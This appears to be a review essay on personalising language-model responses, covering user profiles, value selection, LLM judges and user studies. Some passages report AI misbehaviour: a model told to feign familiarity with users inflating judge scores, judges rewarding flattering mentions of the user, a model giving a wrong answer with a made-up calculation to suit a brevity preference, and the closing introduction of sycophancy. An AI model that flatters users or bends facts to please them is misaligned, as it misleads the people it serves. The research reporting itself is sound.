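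The researchers measured how often six models chose the right strategy, using 128 manually checked test cases:

| What the model received | Correct strategy |
|---|---|
| Only the current request | 21.5% |
| All past conversations | 18.4% |
| Passages that share words with the request | 21.5% |
| Passages similar in meaning to the request | 22.7% |
| A summary of the user | 24.2% |

With so few test cases, most of these differences could be due to chance, but none of the methods helped much. In further tests, models trained for the task always chose the preferred strategy if a past conversation stated it outright, but their accuracy was 21% to 22% when they were given only the user's personality. Training models on worked explanations of how personality relates to strategy raised accuracy by 44 percentage points. These results suggest that the models mainly lacked knowledge of this connection,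 which retrieving better passages wouldn't have supplied.

However, that connection is partly an artefact of the test's design. Psychologists have found correlations between personality and ways of coping, and Jiang and colleagues turned these into rules about which strategies were correct for which users. Real people with the same personality can cope differently, and the researchers warn that such patterns are weak starting assumptions that shouldn't override what a user says. Their test shows a limit of retrieval by similarity, but it doesn't show that inferring people's emotional needs from their hobbies would help them.

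### Selecting the values that a query raises

If an assistant could reliably pick out the relevant entries, the gain might be large. In *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models read a description of a user's values and stylistic preferences and chose which of two responses suited that user. The best models were right less than 75% of the time with the full profile, but more than 99% of the time when the researchers had picked out the relevant preferences for them. The full profile contained those preferences too, so the rest of the profile must have caused the additional errors.

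Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) automated that step in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They used questionnaires in which 959 Americans rated how much they resembled people with various priorities. Each person's answers give a score $u_v$ for each of 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and caring for others. The score is positive if the value matters more to that person than the 19 values do on average. From these, the researchers chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible.

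They also had a language model write 1,501 situations in which two values conflict, each ending in a request for advice. For every situation, a language model gives each value a relevance $r_v$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies the two numbers,

$$s_v = u_v \, r_v$$

and puts the two values with the highest results in the prompt. Suppose someone scores 1.5 on tradition, 1.0 on achievement and 0.8 on caring, and asks about a job offer in another city. If tradition has a relevance of 0, achievement 1 and caring 0.5, the results are 0, 1.0 and 0.4. The prompt would then mention achievement and caring, but not tradition, although tradition is what this person cares about most. It also names up to two relevant values that matter little to the user, so that the model can play them down.

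In two further versions, the researchers changed the model as well as the prompt. One, activation steering, adds a direction associated with each chosen value to the model's internal calculations while it writes. The other adds a small set of extra weights for each value, trained with DPO. To compare the methods, a language model rated how strongly each response expressed the relevant values, and the researchers correlated the resulting ranking of values with the user's own. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

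| What Llama-3.1-8B received | Rank correlation with the user's values | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and trained weights | 0.522 | 3.41 |

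Demographic details helped very little. Supplying the full profile raised the correlation by 0.16, and selecting values raised it by another 0.08. Selecting values helped more on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger model, where it raised the correlation from 0.214 to 0.354. Some of this gain may come from differences in the prompts' instructions rather than from leaving information out. Removing the part about which values to play down lowered the correlation.

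The correlation measures which values a response emphasises, not whether the user would find the advice better. People had difficulty seeing even the change in emphasis. In a separate study, 51 participants rated the selected values at 4.62 out of 6 in the personalised responses and 4.44 in the ordinary ones. The method worked worst for users who prioritise power, status and achievement, perhaps because the models' training discourages advice that favours those values.

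Poole and Jahanbakhsh keep each person's profile $u_v$ the same for all 1,501 situations, and the relevance $r_v$ doesn't depend on who is asking. If selection works, it supports using one stable profile together with a shared judgement about what each situation involves.

### Rewriting or dividing the profile

Selection has to happen again for every query. An assistant could instead prepare a version of the profile for each kind of task. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called AlignXada that learns how to do this from examples:

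1. A language model rewrites the profiles in 20 example cases, following written instructions.
2. The assistant uses the rewritten profiles to respond, and the system scores its responses against the known right answers.
3. Another language model reads the scores and the worst failures, and revises the instructions.
4. After five rounds of revision, the system keeps the instructions that worked best on separate examples.

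The researchers tried this on 13 tasks, including emails, translation, product ranking and reviews, with three models. The rewritten profiles were 23% as long as the full profile and scored higher in 33 of the 39 combinations of task and model. Across all 39, they raised scores by an average of 3.8 points out of 100. Shortening alone doesn't explain the gain, because giving the models only about a fifth of the profile, retrieved by matching words, lowered the average score by 3.5 points. For professional emails, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the right response 47% of the time with the full profile, 36% with the retrieved passages and 59% with the rewritten profile.

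But the profiles in this test contained an unusual amount of irrelevant material, because Liu and colleagues had made each one by merging the histories of two people, one from a dataset of conversations and the other from a dataset of purchases and reviews. When each profile covered only one person, the gains were only 1.3 points on the conversational tasks and 1.7 on the shopping tasks, and the rewritten profiles were 41% and 48% as long as the originals. Accuracy on the conversational tasks was still only about 34%, when guessing among four options would give 25%.

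Accuracy was low partly because only 34% of the original profiles contained the preference the assistant needed. When it was there, rewriting kept it 83% of the time. Better rewriting could preserve it in some of the other 17% of cases, but can't supply a preference missing from the original profile. Rewriting can also remove useful detail. When the researchers rewrote a structured record that listed preferences field by field, accuracy fell slightly, from 32.9% to 32.1%.

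A profile can also be kept in separate parts from the start. *PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,500 simulated users separate preferences for up to 20 domains, such as music, flights and restaurants, and removed the domains that a user had no interest in. Of the benchmark's 111 tasks, 25 involve several domains, as when a user books a flight, a hotel and a car for one trip. A language model scored the assistant from 1 to 4 on how well it adapted to the user.

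Six of the seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested scored lower on tasks that crossed domains. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, scored 2.13 on tasks in one domain and 2.01 on tasks in several. Summaries of the user's past interactions raised these scores to 2.59 and 2.32, while demographic information raised them only to 2.16 and 2.05. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare these summaries with the same information in one undivided profile, so their results don't show that dividing the information helps.

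Domains are a natural way to store preferences such as a favourite cuisine or a window seat, which matter only within one domain. They are less useful for preferences about tone or length, which can vary within a domain. Emojis may suit a message to a friend but not one to a court clerk, though both count as messaging.

### What if the profile contains conditions?

A single profile might avoid these failures if its preferences were conditional, such as "brief for code, thorough for health" or "humorous with friends, plain in official letters". The preferences in BenchPreS had no such conditions, and Yoon and colleagues didn't test whether adding them would have prevented the errors. But their extra instruction worked rather like one general condition, and most models given it made far fewer errors with the same profiles.

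A learned vector can also stay fixed while the assistant's style changes with the task. For example, one of LoRe's base rewards could favour short answers about code and long answers about health, and a user whose vector gives that reward a high weight would get both.

The simplest version of this idea stores one number per user and lets the task determine how much it counts. If $a_u$ is how much more detail a user generally wants than other people do, the best level of detail for that user in task $t$ is

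$$m + b_t + \lambda_t a_u$$

where $m + b_t$ is the average that people want in that task, and the multiplier $\lambda_t$ is the same for everyone. For humour in official letters, $\lambda_t$ would be close to zero, because people who love jokes and people who hate them want equally few in a letter to a court. The relevance scores in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method have a similar role.

This formula fits Ana and Ben perfectly, even though their preferences include a user-task interaction. Ana generally wants two points less detail than average and Ben two points more. With a multiplier of 1.5 for code and 0.5 for health, the formula gives Ana $4 - 3 = 1$ for code and $8 - 1 = 7$ for health, and it gives Ben 7 and 9. The multipliers can come from other users' data, so the assistant doesn't have to learn separately how Ana differs from other people in each task.

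With only two users, some choice of multipliers always works. This can fail with a third user. Cara wants level 1 for code, like Ana, and level 9 for health, like Ben. Since Ana and Cara want the same level for code, the formula has to give them the same number, so they also get the same answer about health. Storing a second number for each person solves this. With as many numbers per person as there are tasks, a profile can represent any combination of preferences, because each number can stand for one task. Preferences that change between tasks therefore don't rule out every fixed profile.

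Such a profile requires more data and more careful reading. Covering each of the five preferences in BenchPreS separately in each of the 20 domains in PersonaLens would take 100 rules, and a new user would have given evidence for hardly any of them. The assistant also has to find the rule that applies, and EVALUESTEER suggests that models make more mistakes as the profile includes more irrelevant entries. Some conditions are entirely personal. For example, a researcher in CUPID wants to emphasise different methods for Dr Chen and Dr Park. Other users' data can't reveal that rule, so the assistant has to learn it from the researcher or ask.

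The kinds of profile compare as follows for Ana and Ben, if the system knows their preferences exactly:

| What the assistant uses | Average loss | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One level for every task | 5 | The task changes what people want |
| One fixed difference from other people | 1 | Differences between people are larger in some tasks than in others |
| One difference, multiplied by a number for each task | 0 | People's order changes between tasks, as with Cara |
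| A separate rule for each task | 0 | The task is new, or the assistant applies the wrong rule |

One profile can't set the same level of an attribute for every task, because people set up chatbots differently for coding and for wellbeing. It also can't raise or lower attributes such as humour by the same amount in every task, because someone who jokes a lot would then get extra jokes in a letter to the court. One profile could still work if the assistant applied it differently in each task.

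Whether one number per attribute would be enough depends on how often real people resemble Cara. The adolescents' values give a rough indication. An estimated 20 to 35% of stable differences didn't carry over between roles. The third kind of profile would miss this variation, because multiplying everyone's differences by the same positive number doesn't change a correlation. If preferences about responses behave similarly, an assistant would need either more numbers for each user or some rules that apply only to that user.

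## Do people prefer personalised responses to generic ones?

A user profile is worth having only if responses written with it are better than those written without it. To test this, researchers have a model answer the same request with and without information about the user, and a judge compares the two answers without knowing which is which. The best judge would be the user, but most studies rely on other people or a language model because their users are anonymous or invented.

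In two 2026 tests built from real conversations, judges preferred the personalised response only about 45% of the time. When users judge responses personalised for them, the results range from a clear gain to no gain.

### From past conversations to a personalised response

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) splits personalising a response into three stages and reports human checks of each one. The dataset covers 50 users and 550 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Three paid raters recruited online made the judgements in the main study.

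In the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, read each user's conversations and listed lasting facts about that person, such as "user is a Java developer". The raters checked 1,983 of these facts, making 5,949 judgements. Some of the facts were about invented users from earlier benchmarks, including CUPID and PersonaLens. The raters doubted or rejected an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real.

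More than half of the doubtful facts (54%) were overgeneralisations. For example, the model inferred from one translation request that the user was learning French. In another 16%, the model mistook details of the task for facts about the user, such as the five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter. These errors seem fairly easy to reduce. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the raters' labels and sent the facts it flagged back to the model for revision. In a trial with 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

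The second stage was choosing which facts should affect the answer to a new prompt. The raters made 11,919 judgements on nearly 4,000 pairs of a fact and a prompt, and marked about 20% of the facts as relevant. Five language models marked 40 to 60%, and the majority of raters considered more than 60% of the models' choices irrelevant. For example, one small model marked the fact that a user was "creative" as relevant to explaining modes and scales in music theory. Training that model on the raters' labels raised the share of its choices that were right from 27% to 61%.

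Agreement was higher among the models (Cohen's kappa of 0.60) than among the raters (0.43), but it was only 0.30 between the models and the raters. A verdict shared by several models is therefore weak evidence that people would agree with it.

In the final stage, the five models wrote responses using only the facts that most raters had judged relevant, so poor selection of facts couldn't affect the result. The raters saw each personalised response beside a generic one, in random order. For each relevant fact, they gave a score from 1 (strongly prefer the generic response) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one). This produced 1,101 ratings of 80 pairs. The raters judged 54.6% of the personalised responses to be no better than the generic ones.

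That figure includes ties, because a score of 3 meant no preference. The average score was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalisation. Responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a little above 3, while personalisation made responses from two open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, slightly worse.

The raters were not the users, who are anonymous in WildChat. The new prompts came from a different dataset, so the raters had to imagine what a stranger would want from an answer to a question the stranger had never asked. Their scores agreed only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.33), and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge. The raters also knew which fact each response was supposed to take into account, which favoured personalisation. A real user could still value a change that a stranger wouldn't notice, or dislike one that a stranger found thoughtful.

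### What LLM judges reward

The five models also judged the same pairs of responses. All of them were more favourable to personalisation than the human raters were:

| Judge | Average score (3 = no preference) | Rank correlation with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
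| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Llama inflated its scores the most but ranked the responses most like the humans did. A judge that inflates the score of every personalised response by the same amount can still compare two personalised systems fairly, but it is unreliable for comparing either of them with a generic response, because it inflates only the personalised score.

The correlations are low partly because people disagree. The three raters agreed so weakly that another rater like them would correlate at only about 0.44 with their average. The best LLM judges had correlations not far below that.

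Scores are inflated partly because some models favour answers that mention the user. Several open models gave higher scores to responses with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", whereas human raters scored responses with and without such phrases almost the same. Models that used these phrases more often in their own responses also raised their scores more for them when judging.

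Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, produced an extreme version of this error. They told a Qwen model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about anyone. An LLM judge's average score for personalisation rose from 1.9 to 8.9 out of 10, while its score for overall quality fell from 8.1 to 6.5. When the judge could check the responses against a random user's attributes, the false familiarity raised the personalisation score only from 4.9 to 5.5.

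Some evidence supports LLM judges too. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 90% of comparisons. The annotators, nine graduate students in computer science, read a profile and picked the more personalised and useful response. They weren't the users, so the result shows that the judge and the students had similar ideas about what such a person would want.

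Outsiders don't always share a user's preferences. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human judges agreed with one another on 94% of ordinary prompts but only 40% of personalised ones. Agreement between humans and LLM judges fell from 90% to 50%. The personalised sample was small, so the exact figures are unreliable, but annotators reported a plausible difficulty in judging from the perspective of someone whose preferences they might not share.

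Simulated users have the cruder fault of favouring the conversation they see first. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each PRISM participant, hold four conversations and rank them. It ranked the first conversation top 45% of the time and the last only 7% of the time. The order was random, so each position should have come top about 25% of the time. For the real participants, each position came top between 23% and 29% of the time.

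Information about the user can make a judge more accurate. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) introduces an evaluator that matched human satisfaction labels more closely when it was given a short memory of the user. But access to a profile doesn't guarantee that a judge can use it. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models can pick the response that suits a particular user, GPT-5.1 was right only 65 to 71% of the time.

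### A test on dissatisfied users

Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, used 1,000 requests from the logs of a popular Chinese assistant, covering 12 kinds of task. Each request came with a profile of the person who made it. The profile contained seven facts:

- how often the user rates responses, and whether the ratings are mostly likes or dislikes
- age group
- the price tier of the user's device
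- how heavily the user relies on AI
- stage of life, such as student or parent
- type of region, such as city or countryside
- level of education

Seven assistants answered each request twice, with prompts that differed only in whether they included the profile. Hong and colleagues then compared the two responses using a language model they had trained to predict users' preferences. They ran the model on each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

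| Comparisons | Personalised response preferred |
|---|---|
| All, judge given the user's profile | 45.2% |
| All, judge not given the profile | 37.5% |
| Expressive users | 62.8% |
| Critical users | 61.3% |
| Lenient users | 43.9% |
| Silent users | 39.5% |
| Light responders | 38.1% |
| No earlier dialogue | 50.2% |
| Some earlier dialogue | 41.2% |

The five groups in the middle of the table are based on how people had rated the assistant over the previous 30 days. Silent users and light responders made up about two-thirds of the sample, so the overall figure mostly reflects their preferences. If all five groups were weighted equally, the two kinds of response would do about equally well.

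Giving the judge the user's profile raised the personalised responses' share by 7.7 percentage points. To test how much of this increase depended on the profile matching the user, Hong and colleagues kept the responses the same but gave the judge a scrambled profile. This removed 57% of the increase, or about 4.4 points. The other 3.3 points came from giving the judge any profile at all.

The control shows that the judge detected when a response fitted the profile. That isn't surprising, since the assistants had written the responses from the same profile. The control doesn't show that the users would have noticed or cared.

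### Users, tasks and earlier dialogue

The personalised responses' share varied by 25 points across the five feedback groups, but only by 4 points between work and everyday life. Hong and colleagues conclude that differences between users matter much more than differences between tasks. The comparison is uneven, because it divides users into five groups but tasks into only two broad categories, and averaging within each category hides differences between tasks. Across the 12 kinds of task, the share ranged from 39% for looking up professional information to 50% for creative entertainment. Across 16 subject areas, it ranged from 38% for law to 51% for current affairs. The spread across users was therefore about twice as wide as the spread across tasks, rather than six times as wide.

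The judge could also see each user's feedback habits in the profile, so some of the difference between groups may come from how the judge interprets words such as "critical". These percentages measure where personalisation helped, not how much people's preferences varied, so they can't be used to estimate the user-task interaction.

The profiles were most useful at the start of a conversation. With no earlier dialogue, the judge chose the personalised response half the time. This fell to 43% after one earlier turn and to 40% after four or more, probably because the conversation already reveals much of what a coarse profile could suggest, and more accurately. For example, a user's request for a simpler explanation is better evidence of what they need than their age or level of education.

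Six of the seven assistants also tended to shorten their responses when they had a profile, and the more an assistant did this, the more often its personalised responses lost (a correlation of 0.96). The exception was GPT-5.5, whose personalised responses won in all five feedback groups, with win rates from 57% for light responders to 72% for critical users. Every other assistant lost in at least three groups. Shorter responses did badly even though verbosity had been one of the most common complaints in the original sessions. The assistants may have cut useful material, or the judge may have favoured length.

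### How far to trust the trained judge

The judge in UXBench Pro predicts users' preferences better than most. On 800 pairs of responses with preferences taken from the users' own logs, it agreed with the user 77% of the time without the user's profile and 82% with it. Human annotators averaged 83%, while the best off-the-shelf model managed 65% without a profile. But for some pairs the logs didn't record an explicit choice. The user had asked for a new answer, and the researchers assumed that the second answer was better.

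Random mistakes by the judge can't explain the overall result, because they pull every measured share towards 50%. If an 82%-accurate judge errs equally in both directions, a measured share of 45.2% implies a true share of about 42%. A systematic bias, such as a preference for longer responses, could explain the result.

The sample isn't typical either, because all the requests came from sessions in which users had given negative feedback. Hong and colleagues chose these sessions to make the test difficult, and the results might differ for requests that assistants usually handle well. Finally, none of the seven facts in the profile directly describes what the user wants from an answer. An assistant can infer little about that from knowing that someone lives in a city and owns an expensive phone, so the test is better evidence about coarse profiles than about records of someone's past choices.

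### Which methods work when users differ by design?

A judge's biases matter less in Spohn and colleagues' benchmark. Each simulated user has a recognisable writing style, such as enthusiastic, and a hidden preference about responses, such as wanting them to be persuasive. The researchers pair styles with preferences at random and draw new pairs for each run, so enthusiastic users may want persuasive responses in one run and the opposite in another.

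Suppose the judge always gives persuasive responses two points too many. This raises the reward when users want persuasion and lowers it equally when they want to avoid it, so the bias averages to zero. Spohn and colleagues proved that a model with no information about the user gets an average reward of zero, whatever the judge's biases. A personalised model can't do better by relying on stereotypes about enthusiastic people, and has to learn from training feedback how users' traits relate to the responses they want.

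They compared three methods, none of which could see the users' preferences directly:

- **Retrieval** finds three training users whose messages resemble the new user's and puts examples or summaries of what those users liked into the prompt.
- **Prompt optimisation** converts the user's past messages into a learned vector that goes in front of the prompt.
- **Routing** uses a classifier to predict which of ten style preferences matters most to the user, then gives the model a plain instruction, such as to be persuasive.

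The table shows how often each method beat a generic response, leaving out ties. I have converted the published win–loss ratios into percentages.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Another generic response | 50% | 51% |
| Retrieval with examples | 50% | 54% |
| Retrieval with summaries | 49% | 54% |
| Prompt optimisation | 50% | – |
| Routing | 58% | 64% |
| Routing with the true preference | 62% | 74% |

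Only routing clearly helped with both models. Retrieval may have failed with Llama because a small model has trouble working out a style from examples, whereas routing gives it explicit instructions. With Qwen, the ten-point gap between the last two rows comes from wrong guesses about the user's preference. The gap narrowed when the classifier had more messages from the user. Routing won 60% of comparisons with one message, 64% with two and 69% with four. Routing also needed data from many other users, and its win rate fell to 55% when the number of training users dropped from 4,000 to 500.

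Even with the right instruction, Qwen lost about a quarter of the comparisons. Some requests, such as short factual questions, leave little room for style, and a generic response sometimes matches the user's taste by chance. Personalising with routing also lowered Qwen's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on a general knowledge test and by 10.5 on a test of common misconceptions.

The researchers assigned the preferences, so these results show that some methods fail even when users definitely differ, but they can't show that real users differ. The random links may also make the task harder than it is in practice, since the way people write probably reveals something about how they like to be answered.

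### When users judge responses written for them

The largest blind comparison by users themselves is PRISM-X. Each of the 530 returning participants wrote a prompt, saw responses from four models side by side and then talked to all four. They did this four times, covering a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. All four models were versions of Llama:

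| Model | Chosen as best first response | Rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, with a vector for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Generic, with the user's profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The ratings are on a 100-point scale. Most of the personally trained model's advantage came from training on PRISM ratings in general rather than from personalisation. Payment followed the same pattern, with participants saying they would pay 43 cents a week more for the personally trained model than for the generic one, and 33 cents more for the pooled model than for the generic one.

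Putting a profile in the prompt, which is closer to what commercial assistants do, made responses worse. Length explains much of this. The prompted models' first responses averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the generic model, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a response being chosen by 1.57. A response 44 characters shorter should therefore have about 0.82 times the odds, close to the measured 0.80. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used fairly small models and simple prompts, and that prompting probably works better with the most capable models.

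The same calculation helps separate the effect of personal fit from that of length in the two trained models. Their first responses averaged 355 characters, which should raise the odds by a factor of about 1.25. The pooled model's odds were 1.31 times the generic model's, only slightly more than length would predict. The personally trained model's odds were 1.46 times the generic model's, so individual training seems to have improved the odds beyond the effect of longer answers.

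Shenfeld and colleagues reported a larger gain, a 67% win rate over GPT-4o (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), but their study had only 28 volunteers. Each volunteer chose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. The system learned their preferences from the first 15 choices and was tested on the other 15. The study did not test a version adapted to the volunteers' average preferences, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adapting to each person.

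### Longer studies with real users

Blind comparisons make small differences easy to see, but people don't normally use assistants that way. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no personal information, another's received summaries of the earlier sessions, and a third's had a description of the participant based on a long survey.

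People in both personalised groups noticed that the chatbot knew about them, but they didn't find its responses more appropriate or the chatbot more competent. Ratings of its usefulness rose over the five days at about the same rate in all three groups. Each participant used only one version, so the study could have missed a small benefit that a side-by-side comparison would reveal.

After the first session, people in the personalised groups were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less willing to follow the chatbot's advice. The memory group's chatbot had no memories to use yet, only instructions to personalise, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these instructions may explain the difference. If so, an assistant can put people off by trying to sound personal before it knows anything about them, while an LLM judge may reward it for trying. Willingness to follow advice later rose faster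 in the survey group than in the group without personalisation.

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) followed 40 people who used an AI diary companion for four months. Each of the 1,872 sessions was randomly assigned one of seven memory settings, ranging from a summary of past conversations to the summary plus every previous message. With the fullest memory, the model answered 70% of questions on standard memory tests correctly, compared with 20% for the summary alone. But users' satisfaction hardly changed, staying within 0.06 standard deviations of its level with the summary alone. Every setting included the summary, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would be as satisfied with no memory at all.

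One reason is that users seldom needed the conversation history. The user or the companion referred to an earlier conversation in only about 3.5% of sessions. The model also made poor use of the history it had. Sumida and colleagues collected 72 moments when a user had mentioned something from an earlier conversation. With the full history, the model correctly answered 79% of direct questions about those events, but only 8% of the relevant facts appeared in its ordinary replies. For example, when one user planned to relax with music that the companion had recommended, the model replied with wishes for calm and comfort but named none of the musicians, although it could list them when asked.

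Satisfaction scores were 0.56 standard deviations higher in sessions where the companion picked up on the user's reference than in those where it missed it. The analysis covered only 48 sessions across both groups. The comparison also wasn't randomised, so people may have been happier in conversations that were already going well.

Whether people welcome personalisation also depends on how much they have already decided. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 20 people did software tasks with ChatGPT, which had access to saved memories about most of them. They generally liked personalisation when it saved them effort or brought in relevant information, but some people doing planning tasks found it unhelpful because they already knew what they wanted.

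### Do these failures count against the idea or the methods?

A personalised response can fail to beat a generic one because users hardly differ or because the system misjudges them. Under the squared loss used earlier, a generic response's average loss is the variance of users' ideals plus the squared distance between the response and their mean. A personalised response's average loss is the average squared error of the system's guess about the user, plus any harm from adapting, such as leaving out useful detail. If the two tie, both losses might be 4, in which case better guesses would help users a lot, or both might be 0.1, in which case better guesses would hardly help. A win rate can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure the size of the losses.

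Several results suggest that the methods are at fault. In UXBench Pro, GPT-5.5 gave better responses with the same profiles that made other assistants' responses worse, so the profiles contained something useful, at least according to the judge. On pairs of responses that differed in how well they matched the user's preferred style, the profile also raised the trained judge's accuracy at predicting users' real choices from 62% to 76%. The profile wouldn't have helped if everyone had the same taste in style.

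The failures in the Re-Centering study are harder to interpret. Its models received facts that the raters considered relevant, so selection wasn't the problem. The models may have used the facts clumsily, but a fact can also be relevant without revealing a preference. For example, two Java developers may want quite different explanations of the same error.

PRISM-X is the stronger evidence against large differences between users. Its personal model learned from people's own ratings rather than from facts about them, and still barely beat the pooled model. This fits the earlier finding that a person's own reward model predicted their choices about as well as a random other person's model did. However, participants had given only a modest number of ratings, two years earlier, and the model was small. With so little data, even good partial pooling would leave the estimates of most people's preferences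 close to the average.

A swap test would better distinguish the two explanations. Each person would compare three unlabelled responses: a generic one, one adapted to them and one adapted to another participant. If people preferred their own version to the other person's, the system would have learned something about them as individuals. If both adapted versions beat the generic one equally, the system would have found an improvement that suits everybody. Hong and colleagues ran a similar check by scrambling the profile that their judge saw, but none of these user studies gave people a response written for somebody else. Shenfeld and colleagues could have done so by adding one more response to each of their 15 test prompts.

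## Where should every user get the same response?

Even if a swap test showed that an assistant had learned what each user likes, its developer would still have to decide which parts of a response those preferences should control. Most people would accept letting users choose shorter answers but would not want a drug dose to depend on what the patient hopes to hear. Most of the dispute is about cases in between, such as advice about a quarrel or an explanation of a political issue.

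Cristina Gârbacea makes the broadest case for personalisation in the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, which argues that training on pooled preferences imposes the majority's norms on everyone else. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, also worry about whose preferences count, since fewer than 100 people typically supplied the feedback for models that hundreds of millions used. But they list eleven risks of personalisation alongside nine possible benefits, and often the benefit causes the risk. For instance, a more useful assistant may make people dependent on it, and a more empathetic one may lead them to reveal more about themselves. Their list draws on research into social media, recommender systems and earlier language models, and they didn't measure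 how likely or severe each risk was. Later experiments have tested several of these risks.

### Would the majority lose anything?

Gârbacea calls personalisation a *Pareto improvement*, meaning some people gain and nobody loses. Users with minority preferences would get much better responses, and the majority would get responses as good as before.

This would be true if the system had everyone's exact preferences, but it has to estimate them, and its estimates contain errors. In the earlier partial-pooling example, four observations of each user halved the average loss from 4 to 2. But a user whose ideal is exactly average starts with no loss, and personalisation raises their expected loss to 1 because the system treats some of the noise in their data as a preference. For a user whose ideal lies $a$ points from the mean, the expected loss changes from $a^2$ to $a^2/4 + 1$, so only users more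 than about 1.15 points from the mean gain. If ideals follow a bell curve, 44% of users end up worse off, and 32% still do after sixteen observations. These users could switch personalisation off, but they would have to notice the problem first.

Gârbacea also cites gains of 15 to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of how well models adapt to particular people's behaviour and writing style, but a model that imitates someone's writing well won't necessarily give them answers they prefer.

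One practical objection that Gârbacea considers is that current models are already good enough. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never seen what a personalised assistant could do for them. The PRISM-X participants did see one, and they rated it only slightly above the pooled model.

Another objection is that billions of personal models would cost too much to run. The reply is stronger here, because existing systems can serve thousands of small personal add-ons from a single GPU, the chip that runs these models. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues needed only ten tokens for each person's learned vector, compared with an average of 175 to 581 for a written profile. Reliable data about each person is harder to get. Gârbacea says unstable preferences call for more sophisticated modelling, but no model can recover a preference a person doesn't have.

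### Two ways to set limits

If every assistant behaves differently, regulators may be unable to audit them, and users may not know what to expect. Gârbacea's answer is *bounded personalisation*, which adapts some parts of a response and keeps others the same for everyone:

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adapt freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Adapt with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable users |
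| Same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms other people |

The principle is that people should control what mainly affects themselves. Kirk and colleagues instead divide responsibility by who sets the limit. The law forbids some things, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company decides what its assistant may do, and within the company's limits, users control the rest, such as reading level.

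Under this scheme, one company might let its assistant adopt a user's far-left or far-right values, while another might allow only centrist positions. Gârbacea would require both companies to have safeguards.

Either scheme works only if developers can keep the fixed parts unchanged while the rest adapts. They may not be able to, since Dong and colleagues found that training a reward model on individual users' choices could make it worse at recognising safe responses.

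### Errors of fact

A user's style preference shouldn't change the facts, but stating it in the prompt can change a model's answer. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions with and without a stated preference. One question asked which integer gives 277 when you multiply it by four and add five. With no preference stated, Mistral 7B worked through the steps and correctly answered 68. When the prompt added that the user liked concise answers, the model first answered 62 and then gave a calculation that supposedly led to it.

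With a preference to follow, GPT-4.1 missed 5% of the questions it had answered correctly without one, and Mistral 7B missed 26%. These figures overstate the damage, because the models also got some questions right only when they had a preference. The published overlap between the two sets of correct answers implies that the total number of correct answers fell by only about 2% for GPT-4.1, though by about 14% for Mistral. Some of the errors may also have been formatting errors, because the scoring relied on the letter of the chosen option, which models left out more often when they had a preference to follow.

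Extra text in the prompt might be enough to produce these errors, so trying to please the user may not be the cause. Llama 3 70B got 5.6% of these questions wrong with a relevant preference and 5.5% with an irrelevant one, such as a taste in travel or entertainment. The effect of extra text could also help explain why accuracy fell in PrefDisco.

Okite and colleagues propose a simple remedy in which one model answers the question without seeing the user's preference, and a second edits the answer to suit the user, changing as little as possible. This cut Llama's error rate on these questions from 5.6% to about 1%. The approach fits Gârbacea's scheme well, because it settles the facts before considering the user's preference.

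Writing one answer for everyone and then editing it for each user works less well when the right answer depends on the person. A safe dose can depend on the patient's weight or other medicines, and an assistant that saw this information only at the editing stage would already have chosen the dose. Keeping facts the same for everyone should mean ignoring what users want to be true while still considering their circumstances.

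### When users like agreement

People can also prefer a response that is bad for them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Several experiments have tested whether personalisation increases it.

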